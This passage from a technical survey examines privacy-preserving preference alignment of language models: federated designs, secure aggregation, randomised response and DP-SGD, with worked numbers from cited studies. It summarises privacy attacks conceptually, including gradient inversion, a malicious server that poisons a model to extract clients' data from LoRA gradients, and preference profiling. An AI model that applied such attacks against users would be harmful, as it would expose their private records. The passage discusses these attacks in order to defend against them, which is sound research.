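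Grouping also adds traffic. With M clients and U selectors, every regrouping requires M × U deliveries, though LoRA keeps each one small. If the 200 clients and three selectors regrouped every 50 rounds after a 150-round warm-up, 500 rounds of training would require 4,200 deliveries on top of the usual 5,000 (ten clients per round).

| Design | What a client sends | How the server combines it | Main communication cost |
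|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | A policy trained on its records | Average weighted by number of records | Policy updates, about 17 MB each with LoRA in the original tests |
| FedRLHF | The change in a policy trained on its feedback | Equal average in the main algorithm | Policy updates in every round |
| FedBis | A selector trained on its records | Weighted average, then labels for the policy | Selector updates, which do not grow with the policy |
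| FedBiscuit | A selector, and its error under every selector | Average within groups, then a majority vote | As FedBis, plus periodic delivery of all selectors to all clients |

Some other designs send only reward scores. Others give each client a personalised model, as *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) proposes.

### What updates reveal

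In all four designs, the server can read what each client sends, which is sometimes enough to reveal a label with certainty. Suppose a client takes one DPO step on one record, and the server already has the prompt and both answers, as it usually would with a paid annotator. The server can then compute the direction v and determine the label by checking whether the client's update points along v or directly against it. With more records and steps, the labels are harder to infer, but each one still affects the update.

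Attackers can also recover text they have never seen through gradient inversion, which searches for the training data that would produce a given update. According to *SOMP* (2026), an earlier attack called DAGER can reconstruct entire batches of text exactly, while SOMP is designed for gradients that combine many samples. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026), in *MineGrad*, show that clients are still at risk when they train with LoRA, because a malicious server can send out a poisoned model that embeds their data in their LoRA gradients and then reconstruct the data from those gradients.

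These attacks work on gradients, so a client that sends only the outcome of ten local steps presumably gives an attacker less to work with. It would be unwise to rely on that. *TIGER* (2026) warns that the failure of existing attacks in some settings may lead people to underestimate the real risk. The attacks are designed to recover text like the prompt from the engineer with Parkinson's disease.

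An attacker may care less about single records than about what a person generally likes. *PPA* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2022) introduces a "preference profiling attack", which tries to find the most common class of item in a client's data. The attacking server takes a client's uploaded model and trains it briefly on a few examples of each class. Classes that were common in the client's data change the model much less than unfamiliar ones. A second model, trained in advance on simulated clients, uses this pattern to guess the most common class. The server can make the guess more accurate by choosing which other clients' models to average with the target's before the next round.

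The attack identified the most common class 78% of the time for shopping data and 88% for facial expressions in photographs. Here "preference" means the most common class in an image classifier's data, not a choice between two answers. A similar attack on FedDPO seems feasible, since a server could train a client's policy further on records with a known political leaning and see which leaning changes the policy least. Zhou and colleagues' results don't show how well that would work.

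FedBiscuit gives the server similar information without any attack. The errors a client reports show which selector best fits its preferences. If one selector comes to represent users who support a particular party or follow a particular religion, the list of group members shows who probably shares that affiliation.

The finished model can also leak information about the records used to train it. The membership tests that succeeded against ordinary DPO could succeed against FedDPO. FedBis puts a selector between the records and the policy. A reward model in that position helped in Pappu and colleagues' tests, so the selector should help against people who see only the policy. It doesn't help against other clients, because they receive the selector itself.

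### Hiding each update in a sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server learn the sum of the clients' messages but none of the individual messages. Suppose three clients want to send the updates 4, −1 and 3. Each pair of clients first agrees on a secret random number, or mask. One of the pair adds it and the other subtracts it:

| Client | Update | Mask shared by 1 and 2 | Mask shared by 1 and 3 | Mask shared by 2 and 3 | Message to server |
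|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +50 | −20 | | 34 |
| 2 | −1 | −50 | | +35 | −16 |
| 3 | 3 | | +20 | −35 | −12 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The server receives 34, −16 and −12, which individually reveal nothing useful about the updates. The masks cancel when the server adds these numbers, so it can calculate that the updates sum to 6 and average 2. Real systems do this for every parameter, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large number so that each message looks completely random. They also need a way to remove the masks of clients that disconnect partway through.

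The method can weight each client's update by the size of its dataset. Each client multiplies its update by its number of records before masking it, and sends that number in a separate masked message. The server divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of records.

Secure aggregation would stop the preference profiling attack as Zhou and colleagues describe it, because that attack needs each client's model in readable form. It would also hide the sign that gave away a single label. But it leaves a good deal exposed:

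- The sum is still visible. If all three clients belong to the same small community, it shows what they have in common.
- Clients can work together. If clients 2 and 3 tell the server their updates, it subtracts −1 and 3 from 6 and learns that client 1 sent 4. A dishonest server could get the same result by inventing clients 2 and 3.
- The averaged model still goes out to clients and eventually to the public, with whatever it has memorised.
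- The server can no longer inspect individual updates, which makes it harder to spot a client that is trying to sabotage the model.

FedBiscuit fits this method less well than the other designs. The server could securely add up the selectors within each group, but it needs each client's errors separately to form the groups.

Ye and colleagues kept the standard averaging procedure in *OpenFedLLM* partly for compatibility with secure aggregation, but they did not use secure aggregation in their preference experiments. According to Jiang and colleagues, nobody had integrated secure aggregation with preference optimisation by 2026. They believe that combining them would require new protocols, because DPO's loss compares two answers. That seems too pessimistic for FedDPO, since the server needs only a weighted sum of the updates, whichever loss produced them.

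### Guarantees and real use

FedDPO, FedRLHF, FedBis and FedBiscuit all keep records on the client, but none has a formal privacy guarantee. Fan and colleagues leave differential privacy to future work. Jiang's theorems for FedDPO cover only convergence. Wu and colleagues write that robust measures prevent other clients from inferring anything about a client's data, but their published algorithm includes neither noise nor encryption. In *FedLLM-Bench*, Ye and colleagues test user-level differential privacy by adding noise during training, but only when training on example answers, not preferences.

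Secure aggregation alone would not fill this gap, because a formal guarantee about the model requires noise.

All of these experiments simulated their clients, even when the records came from real people. A 2025 survey, *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models*, described federated alignment as underexplored, and Jiang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that virtually all progress in alignment still depended on collecting preferences centrally. Daly and colleagues describe Google's system of encrypted uploads, which shows that large-scale private learning from people's devices is practical but isn't evidence that anyone uses such learning to align an assistant.

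Hardware is one obstacle. The FedDPO experiments ran on an A100, a data-centre processor, and Ye and colleagues consider their approach feasible for organisations but much harder on phones. Hospitals or law firms could therefore adopt it sooner than individual users. Each client would then be an institution holding many people's records, and its staff could still read all of them.

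## Adding noise to preference data

The two main ways to make preference training differentially private are randomly flipping labels before training and adding noise to gradients during it. Flipping protects people even if they don't trust the developer, but it protects only the labels and needs much more data to reach the same accuracy.

### Flipping labels

Randomised response comes from a 1965 proposal for surveys on sensitive subjects. For a preference label, it reports the truth with probability

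q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite label with probability 1 − q. A report of A is therefore q/(1 − q) = e^ε times as likely from someone who prefers A as from someone who prefers B, which is the most that label privacy allows when δ is zero. At ε = 1, 73% of the reports are true. A person's own device can do the flipping, so the true label never leaves it.

In the earlier example of 100 users, 90 of whom prefer answer A, an average of 0.731 × 90 + 0.269 × 10 = 68.5 reports favour A and 31.5 favour B. An ordinary reward model fits these reports with a margin of ln(68.5/31.5), or about 0.8, instead of 2.2. More users wouldn't help, because the average split would stay the same.

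The developer knows how often labels flip, however, and can undo the effect on average. Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, do this by changing the loss. If h is the model's reward margin in favour of the reported answer, their loss for one record is, up to a constant factor,

−[ q · log σ(h) − (1 − q) · log σ(−h) ] / (2q − 1)

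Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the true label. At ε = 1, a report of A counts as 1.58 votes for A and −0.58 votes for B. The 68.5 reports for A and 31.5 for B give A 68.5 × 1.58 − 31.5 × 0.58 = 90 votes, which is correct.

Dividing by 2q − 1 is the same as multiplying by

c = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

which is 2.16 at ε = 1. One changed report now moves A's total by 2.16 votes instead of one, so the correction also magnifies chance fluctuations. Suppose the 100 users are a random sample from a population in which 90% prefer A. An estimate of that share from true labels is typically off by 3 percentage points, and an estimate from corrected reports by 10. (The error grows by more than 2.16 because the reported split is closer to even, and so varies more by chance.) About one time in seven, at least 74 reports favour A and the corrected share exceeds 100%. The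 corrected loss then has no minimum, and the margin would grow forever unless the developer capped it.

Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, describe the effect of noise as a smaller effective sample size, with n labels subject to random flipping being about as informative as n/c² true labels.

| ε | Reports that are true | Correction factor c | True labels that 10,000 reports are worth |
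|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 20 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 4.1 | 600 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 5,800 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.1 | 8,200 |

The developer can also correct for the flips by building them into the probability model. A reported label has probability q · σ(h) + (1 − q) · σ(−h), and the developer maximises the logarithm of that. For the 68.5/31.5 split, this also gives a margin of 2.2. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove a good error bound for this method only when ε exceeded the largest possible reward margin, so they designed the corrected loss. Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, have since proved that the simpler method is near-optimal at every ε.

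The corrected loss gives surprising labels more influence than the ordinary loss does, while the likelihood method gives them much less. Suppose the model is 99% confident in the opposite of a record's label. At ε = 1, the record pushes the margin with a strength of 0.99 under the ordinary loss and 1.57 under the corrected loss. Under the likelihood method, the strength is only 0.02, because the estimated chance that the label was flipped is 97%. This makes training steadier, but it also discounts sincere, unusual preferences as if they had been flipped.

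Choices among more than two answers need more noise for the same privacy. With K answers, randomised response reports the true favourite with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and the correction factor becomes (e^ε + K − 1)/(e^ε − 1). For four answers at ε = 1, only 48% of reports are true and the factor is 3.3. Full rankings are even harder to protect, because reversing a ranking of four answers changes all six of its pairwise labels. A total budget of 1 then leaves 1/6 for each label, and 54% of the labels stay true. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) proposes releasing only a noisy division of the answers into two groups, with noise that depends on rank.

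### Adding noise to gradients

DP-SGD, the standard method of private deep learning since 2016, protects the whole record, including the prompt. Each step updates the model's parameters θ by the rule

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + Z ]

where gᵢ is the gradient of record i in a random batch of about B records, η is the step size, and Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s · C in every parameter.

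Dividing by max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) is called clipping. It shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves shorter ones alone, so with C = 1, gradients of length 0.4 and 5 become 0.4 and 1. Adding or removing one record can then change the sum by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size. Clipping gives no privacy without the noise, since an attacker who knew all the other gradients could subtract them from the sum to recover the remaining one. Clipping also reduces the influence of the records with the largest gradients, which often come from people whose preferences the model doesn't yet fit.

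Each step uses some of the privacy budget, and accounting software adds up the total. Choosing batches at random keeps the total down because, with 100,000 records and a batch size of 256, a given record takes part in about one step in 390, and an attacker doesn't know which ones.

The noise is much larger than the signal. In the FedDPO experiments, LoRA left 4.2 million parameters to train. At s = 1, a noise vector with that many entries has a length of about 2,050 · C, while 256 clipped gradients add up to a vector of length at most 256 · C, when they all point the same way. Training can still work because the noise in any single direction is only about C and tends to cancel out over many steps.

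If only the label is secret, most of this noise is unnecessary. In DPO, the two possible labels push the policy in opposite directions along v, the direction that makes answer A more probable, and the strengths of the two pushes always add up to β. Switching the label therefore changes the gradient by exactly βv, whatever the policy has learned so far. The label affects only this one direction out of millions, and the text alone determines the direction. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* uses this fact in PrivDPO, which randomly rescales each record's loss and so adds noise only along v.

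PrivDPO also avoids computing a separate gradient for every record, each of which would take over 100 gigabytes of memory for a model with 30 billion parameters. Its developers trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and report better results than with the other private methods they tested. They criticise randomised response for biasing DPO, but it does so only without the correction. A developer can also reuse flipped labels for any number of passes without further privacy loss, whereas every pass that draws fresh noise during training uses more of the privacy budget.

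A better optimiser can recover some of the accuracy that DP-SGD loses. Most developers train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale each parameter's step according to its recent squared gradients. Noise inflates those squares, so Chen, Tang and colleagues (2025) subtract the noise's expected contribution in *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment*. With DPO and privacy budgets between 2 and 5, their private AdamW improved alignment scores by up to 15% over earlier methods. The scores came from a reward model and were based on 300 prompts.

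### Who adds the noise

In the local setting, people randomise their own labels before sending them. In the central setting, a trusted trainer collects the true labels and adds the noise. The difference is easiest to see in a simple vote count. One person can change the number of votes for A by at most one, so a trusted trainer can protect everyone at ε = 1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 votes, once, to the total. (The noise follows the Laplace distribution.) When the true share is 90%, the typical errors in percentage points are:

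| Users | No privacy | Central, ε = 1 | Local, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

With 10,000 users, privacy adds almost no error in the central setting. In the local setting, the error is still more than three times what it would be without privacy, and collecting more data does not change that ratio.

Chowdhury and colleagues proved that reward models behave in the same way. Their theorems cover a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a language model. With n records, the extra error in the weights is of order

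local: (1/(e^ε − 1)) · √(d/n)

central: 1/(εn), times a factor that depends on d

Ordinary sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The error added by local privacy shrinks at the same rate, so it remains a fixed multiple of the sampling error, while the error added by central privacy shrinks faster and eventually becomes negligible. In the local setting, Chowdhury and colleagues proved a lower bound that matches what randomised response achieves, so no other way of randomising single labels could do fundamentally better. In the central setting, their upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of about d.

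The central method adds noise once, as a random linear term in the reward model's loss. Its privacy guarantee holds only if training finds the exact minimum of that loss, which is unrealistic for a neural network. An approximate minimum needs some further noise. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 artificial records and 3 to 10 features, the non-private estimates were the most accurate, followed by the central and then the local ones, as expected.

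The constants in these bounds grow exponentially with the largest possible reward margin. When that margin is 5, one of them is about 150. The theorems are therefore a much better guide to how error changes with ε and n than to how large it will be.

### From rewards to policies

An accurate reward model matters only if it leads to a good policy. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, showed that for simplified models, RLHF and DPO both reduce to the same estimation problem. They used this to give the first proof that locally private DPO falls short of the best policy by an amount proportional to c/√n. An earlier analysis of DPO with randomly flipped labels had proved only a rate of n^(−1/4), at which halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. Weng and colleagues extended the c/√n rate to much more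 general policies.

A faster rate is possible if the objective includes the KL penalty. Wu, Thareja and colleagues proved a shortfall of order 1/((e^ε − 1)²n) and, for strict privacy, a matching lower bound. This is consistent with the slower rate because they measure reward minus the penalty, not reward alone. The penalised objective is curved near its optimum, so a small error in the reward model lowers the objective by only about the square of that error.

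They also tested their method by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 38,821 preference records about helpfulness. On about 2,300 test records, the model had a win rate of 53.8% before preference training. Private training gave 53.0% at ε = 0.1, 55.4% at ε = 0.5 and 60.7% at ε = 2. The effective sample size explains much of this pattern. The noisy labels were equivalent to only about 97 true ones at ε = 0.1, compared with 2,300 at ε = 0.5 and 22,500 at ε = 2.

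Ordinary DPO reached 70.4%, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap between it and the private models was due to privacy. This is because the private models used PPO with deliberately cautious reward estimates, and the experiment didn't include a non-private version of that method.

Developers who collect feedback during training need guarantees for the online setting, in which the current policy generates the answers that people compare. Weng and colleagues proved that privacy again multiplies the error by a factor of c, and that the error falls as 1/√T after T rounds. For the penalised objective, Wu, Thareja and colleagues proved that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only as log T/(e^ε − 1)². But their online algorithm would take too much computation to run on a large model, so they tested only the offline one.

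Some labels may also be wrong because people made mistakes or someone sabotaged the data. The damage depends on whether this happens before or after the random flipping. Suppose a saboteur changes five of 100 labels from A to B. If the change comes before the flipping, the corrected share for A falls by 5 percentage points on average. If it comes afterwards, each changed report moves the corrected total by c votes, so at ε = 1 the share falls by almost 11 points.

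Zhou, Wu and Orabona found the same difference in their bounds for RLHF and DPO. Weng and colleagues later tightened those bounds. If a fraction α of the labels is corrupt, an error remains that more data cannot remove. It is proportional to α if the labels are corrupted before they are flipped, and to cα if they are corrupted afterwards. The earlier general bounds had √α in place of α. Federated systems are especially exposed because a dishonest client can skip the flipping and report any label.

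### Many labels from one person

The discussion so far has assumed that each person contributes one label. If someone contributes 50 labels and splits a privacy budget of 1 equally among them, each report is true only 50.5% of the time and the correction factor is about 100. Each report is then worth about one ten-thousandth of a true label.

Under this scheme, the estimate therefore gets worse as each person contributes more labels. If 1,800 annotators each gave 50 labels, their 90,000 reports would carry about as much information as nine true labels. If each gave a single label at ε = 1, the 1,800 reports would carry about as much information as 380 true labels, so the developer would do better to discard 49 of each person's 50 labels.

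Zhang and colleagues designed AUP-RLHF to make the extra labels useful. It needs a trusted trainer, who sees the true labels and computes an average gradient for each person. If everyone's labels come from the same preference model, these averages lie close together, typically within a distance proportional to 1/√m when each person gives m labels. Replacing one person's data then changes the overall average very little, so a little noise is enough to hide the change.

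Each training step works as follows:

1. The trainer samples a group of people and computes each person's average gradient.
2. A noisy test checks whether about four fifths of all pairs of averages lie within a distance τ of each other. If they don't, training stops.
3. The trainer counts how many averages lie within 2τ of each person's. People close to fewer than half the group are left out, those close to at least two thirds stay in, and those in between stay in with a probability that rises with the count.
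4. The trainer averages the remaining gradients, adds Gaussian noise proportional to τ and updates the model.

The design works badly for a divided population. Suppose the two camps among the 100 users have average gradients more than 2τ apart. The 90 who prefer A are close to one another, as are the 10 who prefer B, so 82% of pairs pass the test in step 2. In step 3, each of the 10 is close to only 10 people, so the method always leaves them out. With a split of 85 to 15, only 74.5% of pairs would pass, and training would probably stop. A larger τ would keep everyone in but require more noise.

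For n people with m labels each, the error bounds are as follows, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| | Error in the reward model's weights |
|---|---|
| Randomised response | d√m / (ε√n) |
| AUP-RLHF | d/√(nm) + d√d / (εn√m) |
| Lower bound for any method | d/√(nm) + √d / (εn√m) |

As each person gives more labels, the error of randomised response increases and that of AUP-RLHF decreases. Averaging explains only part of AUP-RLHF's advantage. Unlike randomised response, it requires people to trust the trainer, so it would have the better bound in a large population even with one label per person. AUP-RLHF's bound also assumes a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, and its privacy term is d times larger than the lower bound.

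Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on film reviews, with 2,500 simulated users giving 10 labels each, and on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users giving 50 each. It did better than randomised response and two user-level versions of DP-SGD. But under strict privacy (ε = 3), summaries from every private method lost more than half of their comparisons with summaries from the model before preference training. Raising ε to 8 increased AUP-RLHF's win rate from 39% to 63% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. An ε of 8 gives weak protection, because one person's data could make a result almost 3,000 times as likely.

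AUP-RLHF's advantage over ordinary user-level DP-SGD also disappears under strict privacy. With 50 labels per person at ε = 8, it needed about a quarter as much noise (0.19 against 0.75). At ε = 1, both methods needed the same amount, about 2.4.

### Where noise can enter

Private data can leak from any stage of preference training. Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to make the whole process private. They applied DP-SGD when fine-tuning the model on example answers, when training the reward model, and when training the policy with PPO. In their summarisation experiment, these three stages used 100,000 examples, 179,000 preference records and 200,000 prompts, respectively.

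If each person contributes to only one stage, the whole process has the same ε as a single stage, because one person's data affects only one application of DP-SGD directly and everything later is post-processing. If the same person's data goes into all three stages, the ε values add up, to as much as 12 if each stage has ε = 4. Using separate datasets avoids this but leaves each stage with less training data.

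Wu, Inan and colleagues train the reward model privately as well as the final policy, even though the public sees only the policy. DP-SGD in the last stage hides the effect of one prompt on one gradient. A change to one preference record could alter the reward model, and through it every gradient in every batch, so the noise added in the last stage would be far too small to hide it. The team also changed PPO to go over each batch once instead of the usual several times, because repeated passes would have complicated the calculation of the privacy budget.

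The first task was writing positive film reviews, with rewards from an existing sentiment classifier rather than human preferences. The largest GPT-2 model scored −0.24 before training and 3.20 after private training at ε = 4, close to the best non-private score of 3.45. Learning from human preferences about summaries was harder. At ε = 1, preference training made all three sizes of GPT-2 worse than private fine-tuning alone. At ε = 4, it improved all three, but the largest model reached only 1.06, compared with 1.49 without privacy.

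Some later methods add noise only to the reward model, which is enough when the prompts for the final stage are public. A private reward model can also label answers to public prompts, as in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*. The developer can then train any number of models on these synthetic comparisons.

When several people answer the same question, the developer can add noise while merging their answers. The exponential mechanism picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(ε · votes/2). If 1,000 people vote and one answer leads another by 100 votes, the leader is about 150 times as likely to be picked even at ε = 0.1. Hiding one person's vote in a large group therefore reduces accuracy very little. Flipping the merged answer afterwards reduces accuracy more, but it hides what the group prefers.

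In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) compared three of these entry points using 94 questions from the World Values Survey. They trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to predict a population's typical answer. Flipping the merged answers gave lower error than the exponential mechanism and DP-SGD at most privacy budgets. The comparison favours flipping in some respects. DP-SGD has few gradients to average its noise over with only 1,500 training records, and Qi and colleagues caution that the same ε can mean different levels of protection under different mechanisms.

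The privacy budgets also look stricter than they are. Each question appears in 20 rewordings, and the published formula flips the label of each one separately. An attacker who recovered all 20 labels could infer the population's answer from the most common one, so a budget of 1 for each record amounts to a budget of 20 for that answer.

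## How privacy noise changes what the model does

Private preference training can leave a model worse than it was before, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' summarisation tests at ε = 3. Cho and Sun argue that adding noise directly to the policy makes such failures more likely, and they propose adding it only to the reward model.

### Noise in the policy or in the reward model

DP-SGD has to limit how much one record can change each training step, which is easy only if the gradients have a known maximum length. In DPO, each record pushes the policy along v, the gradient of log π(preferred) − log π(rejected). This gradient has no maximum length, because the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π, and π can be arbitrarily close to zero. Cho and Sun point out that PPO has the same problem, because its built-in clipping limits how far the answer probabilities can move but not how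 long the gradients can be.

Small probabilities only partly explain why gradients can be long. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax function, so the gradient of π normally shrinks as π does. But the gradient also passes through many layers of weights and adds up over every word of an answer, so a developer can't determine its maximum length in advance. DP-SGD therefore has to clip long gradients, which distorts their average. A higher clipping limit reduces the distortion but requires more noise.

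A reward model can avoid this trade-off. Suppose the developer freezes the language model and trains only a final layer, the reward head, which computes the reward as a weighted sum of d features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The gradient for one record is then

−(1 − σ(h)) · [φ(x, preferred) − φ(x, rejected)]

where h is the reward margin in favour of the preferred answer. The factor 1 − σ(h) lies between 0 and 1, so if no feature vector is longer than L, no gradient is longer than 2L. With the clipping limit set at 2L, clipping never changes anything, and the only cost of privacy is noise that averages out to zero.

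Cho and Sun's method has two steps:

1. Train a reward head with DP-SGD on all the records.
2. Use it to choose answers. If there are only a few possible answers, compute the best policy from the exact formula. Otherwise, sample N answers from the reference model and give the user the one with the highest reward.

The second step never uses the private records, so it causes no further privacy loss. It also never changes the language model. If the reward head were pure noise, the second step would on average pick one of the reference model's answers at random. The drawback is computing time, since a system with N = 32 has to write 32 answers for every one it gives.

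Cho and Sun prove a bound on how far the exact version of this policy falls short of the best one, measured by reward minus the KL penalty. They write the weight of the penalty as 1/η, so their η equals 1/β, and a small η means a strong penalty. With n records, the shortfall is at most of order

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²)

The first term is the usual error from learning from a limited sample, and the second is the error added by privacy. Doubling the number of records halves the first and quarters the second. Cho and Sun also prove that no private method can do fundamentally better once n exceeds about d/ε. Their theorem assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and that the reference model has a reasonable chance of producing any answer that training might make likely.

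The formula can understate the effect of privacy because it leaves out constants and logarithms. At ε = 1 and n = 1,000, its second term, the privacy term, is a thousandth of the first, but the logarithms in the proof multiply the privacy term by nearly 4,000 when δ = 10⁻⁵. In Cho and Sun's simulations with 1,000 records and η = 1, relaxing ε from 1 to 2 reduced the shortfall from about 0.043 to 0.020. If the shortfall follows the formula, privacy caused about 70% of it at ε = 1.

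### Falling below the reference model

Cho and Sun simulated preferences with seven features, so they knew the true reward and could measure exactly how good each policy was. They compared their method with two others. One was DPO trained with DP-SGD. The other split the records in half, trained a private reward model on one half, and used DP-SGD to train a policy on the other with a simplified form of PPO.

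Their main measure is the normalised gap:

(value of the best policy − value of the trained policy) / (value of the best policy − value of the reference model)

A gap of 0 means the trained policy is as good as possible, 1 means it is only as good as the reference model, and anything above 1 means it is worse. At η = 0.5, ε = 1 and n = 1,000, the average gap was 0.43 for Cho and Sun's method, 1.06 for the split method and 4.80 for private DPO. Compared with the reference model, private DPO therefore lost nearly four times as much value as perfect training could have gained.

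The strong penalty helps explain this result. It left little to gain, since the best policy beat the reference model by only about 0.056. It also applied to every move away from the reference model, including random ones caused by noise. Raising the clipping limit made both policy-training methods worse, which suggests that noise did more harm here than clipping.

The averages could hide occasional disasters, so Cho and Sun also counted how many of 30 runs ended below the reference model:

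| η | Records | Private reward model only | Private reward model and policy | Private DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 7% | 47% | 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0% | 13% | 3% |
| 2 | 100 | 80% | 77% | 30% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Keeping noise out of the policy therefore does not always prevent harm. With 100 records, the reward model was so inaccurate that following it usually made results worse, and at η = 2 private DPO was much safer. With 1,000 records and η = 1, the two methods performed equally well on average.

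The most dramatic result, the gap of 4.80, comes from a penalty weight of β = 2. Cho and Sun's language-model experiment used β = 0.5 for private DPO. This corresponds to η = 2, a setting where private DPO did well in the simulations. The experiment and the simulations are only roughly comparable, because the scale of the rewards also matters. The simulations are good evidence for private reward models when developers want to keep the trained model very close to the reference model, and weaker evidence otherwise.

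### A test on real preference records

In their language-model experiment, Cho and Sun trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 32,000 records from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They checked how often each method scored the preferred answer above the rejected one on 8,000 other records, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Parameters trained | Score used | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
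|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reward model only | 2,049 | Reward | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Private reward model and policy | 102,400 (policy) | Log-probability of the answer | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| Private DPO | 102,400 | Log-probability of the answer | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |

The lead of six or seven points is hard to interpret because the methods were scored differently. Scoring answers by total log-probability favours short ones whatever the policy has learned, because the total falls with every word. It would have been fairer to measure how much training raised each answer's probability relative to the reference model, as DPO does. The methods also differed by a factor of 50 in the number of trained parameters, and noise is harder to overcome when it affects more parameters.

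Privacy may not be the main reason for the low scores. Increasing ε from 0.5 to 2 greatly reduces the noise, but it raised the reward model's accuracy by less than a point and hardly changed the other scores. Cho and Sun suggest that the reward head soon learns all it can from the frozen features. They don't report scores for non-private training or for the original model, which would show how much privacy lowered the scores.

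An accurate reward model also doesn't prove that users get better answers. Cho and Sun illustrate answer selection with a single prompt and report no win rate for the selected answers.

### Answers that are more spread out

If noise weakens what a model learns, it might also keep the model from predicting too confidently that everyone shares one opinion. Qi and colleagues report such a result from their study of private alignment with survey data.

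Qi and colleagues began by attacking a model trained without privacy protection on average answers from different regions in the World Values Survey. The attacker can read the model's weights but has never seen the training data. The attacker reconstructs each region's typical answers from the model and uses them to work out which region a record came from. The attack was likely to succeed. Qi and colleagues used it to show why survey data need protection, but they judged private models by their accuracy, so the experiments don't show how much each privacy mechanism would weaken the attack.

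Error here is the average distance between the predicted and true answers, as a share of the scale. For the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, non-private training had an error of 0.092, or about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. The lowest errors with privacy were 0.089 for flipping, 0.129 for the exponential mechanism and 0.145 for DP-SGD.

We can learn little about strict privacy from these figures, since they required budgets of 16, 32 and 513. Flipping's apparent advantage over non-private training at ε = 16 must come from training settings or chance, because the two models almost certainly learned from identical labels. With four possible answers, there is only about one chance in 2,000 that flipping changes even one of the 1,500 training labels. Each result comes from a single run, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the surprising ones.

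Qi and colleagues also trained models on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with the distribution of people's answers in each country. They measured how similar the model's answer probabilities were to the human distribution, with 1 meaning identical. The original model scored 0.686.

| Mechanism | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.748 | 0.836 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
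| Exponential mechanism | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.826 | 0.843 |

Flipping kept about 40% of the improvement from non-private training at ε = 1 and about 96% at ε = 5. DP-SGD never reached 0.748.

The models also differed in how strongly they favoured one answer. In the target distributions, the most popular answer had an average share of 58%. Models trained with large privacy budgets (weak privacy) gave their most likely answer an average probability of 75%, which exaggerates agreement. Under strong privacy, that average was below 51%. Qi and colleagues conclude that strong privacy better preserves the diversity of responses.

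The extra spread could reflect the range of human opinion or just the noise. Suppose 58% of a country choose the first of four answers, 30% the second, 12% the third and nobody the fourth. Random flipping at ε = 1 turns these shares into about 35%, 27%, 21% and 17%. A model that learned them would look more diverse, but about one time in six it would give an answer that nobody chose. Flipping moves the answers to every question towards an equal split, even if the whole country agrees.

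The similarity scores also suggest that the extra spread is noise. Under strong privacy (ε = 1), the model's similarity to the human distribution was well below the non-private score. It should have been higher if the extra spread matched what people in the minority believe. A developer could use the corrected loss to undo the average effect of the flips, and training would then no longer push the model to give the fourth answer.

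Weak privacy does not cause the excess certainty either. At ε = 20, flipping changes almost no labels, so the model is as overconfident as one trained without privacy. A developer who wants answers as varied as people's opinions would do better to train the model on the full distribution, which Qi and colleagues recommend for future work.

Each of these budgets protects a single label, but a respondent contributes many labels. Under Qi and colleagues' conversion, ε = 1 per label becomes ε = 94 for someone who answered all 94 questions in the World Values Survey experiments, before counting the rewordings.

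### Factual errors

Flatter probabilities can also make a model less truthful. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied models trained with DP-SGD on ordinary text, not on preference data. Their results therefore do not establish that private preference training has the same effect.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were written after the model's original training data. They then asked it to write articles on those subjects. An automatic system split each article into separate claims and checked them against the real one. The share of correct claims was:

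| Training | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned, no privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

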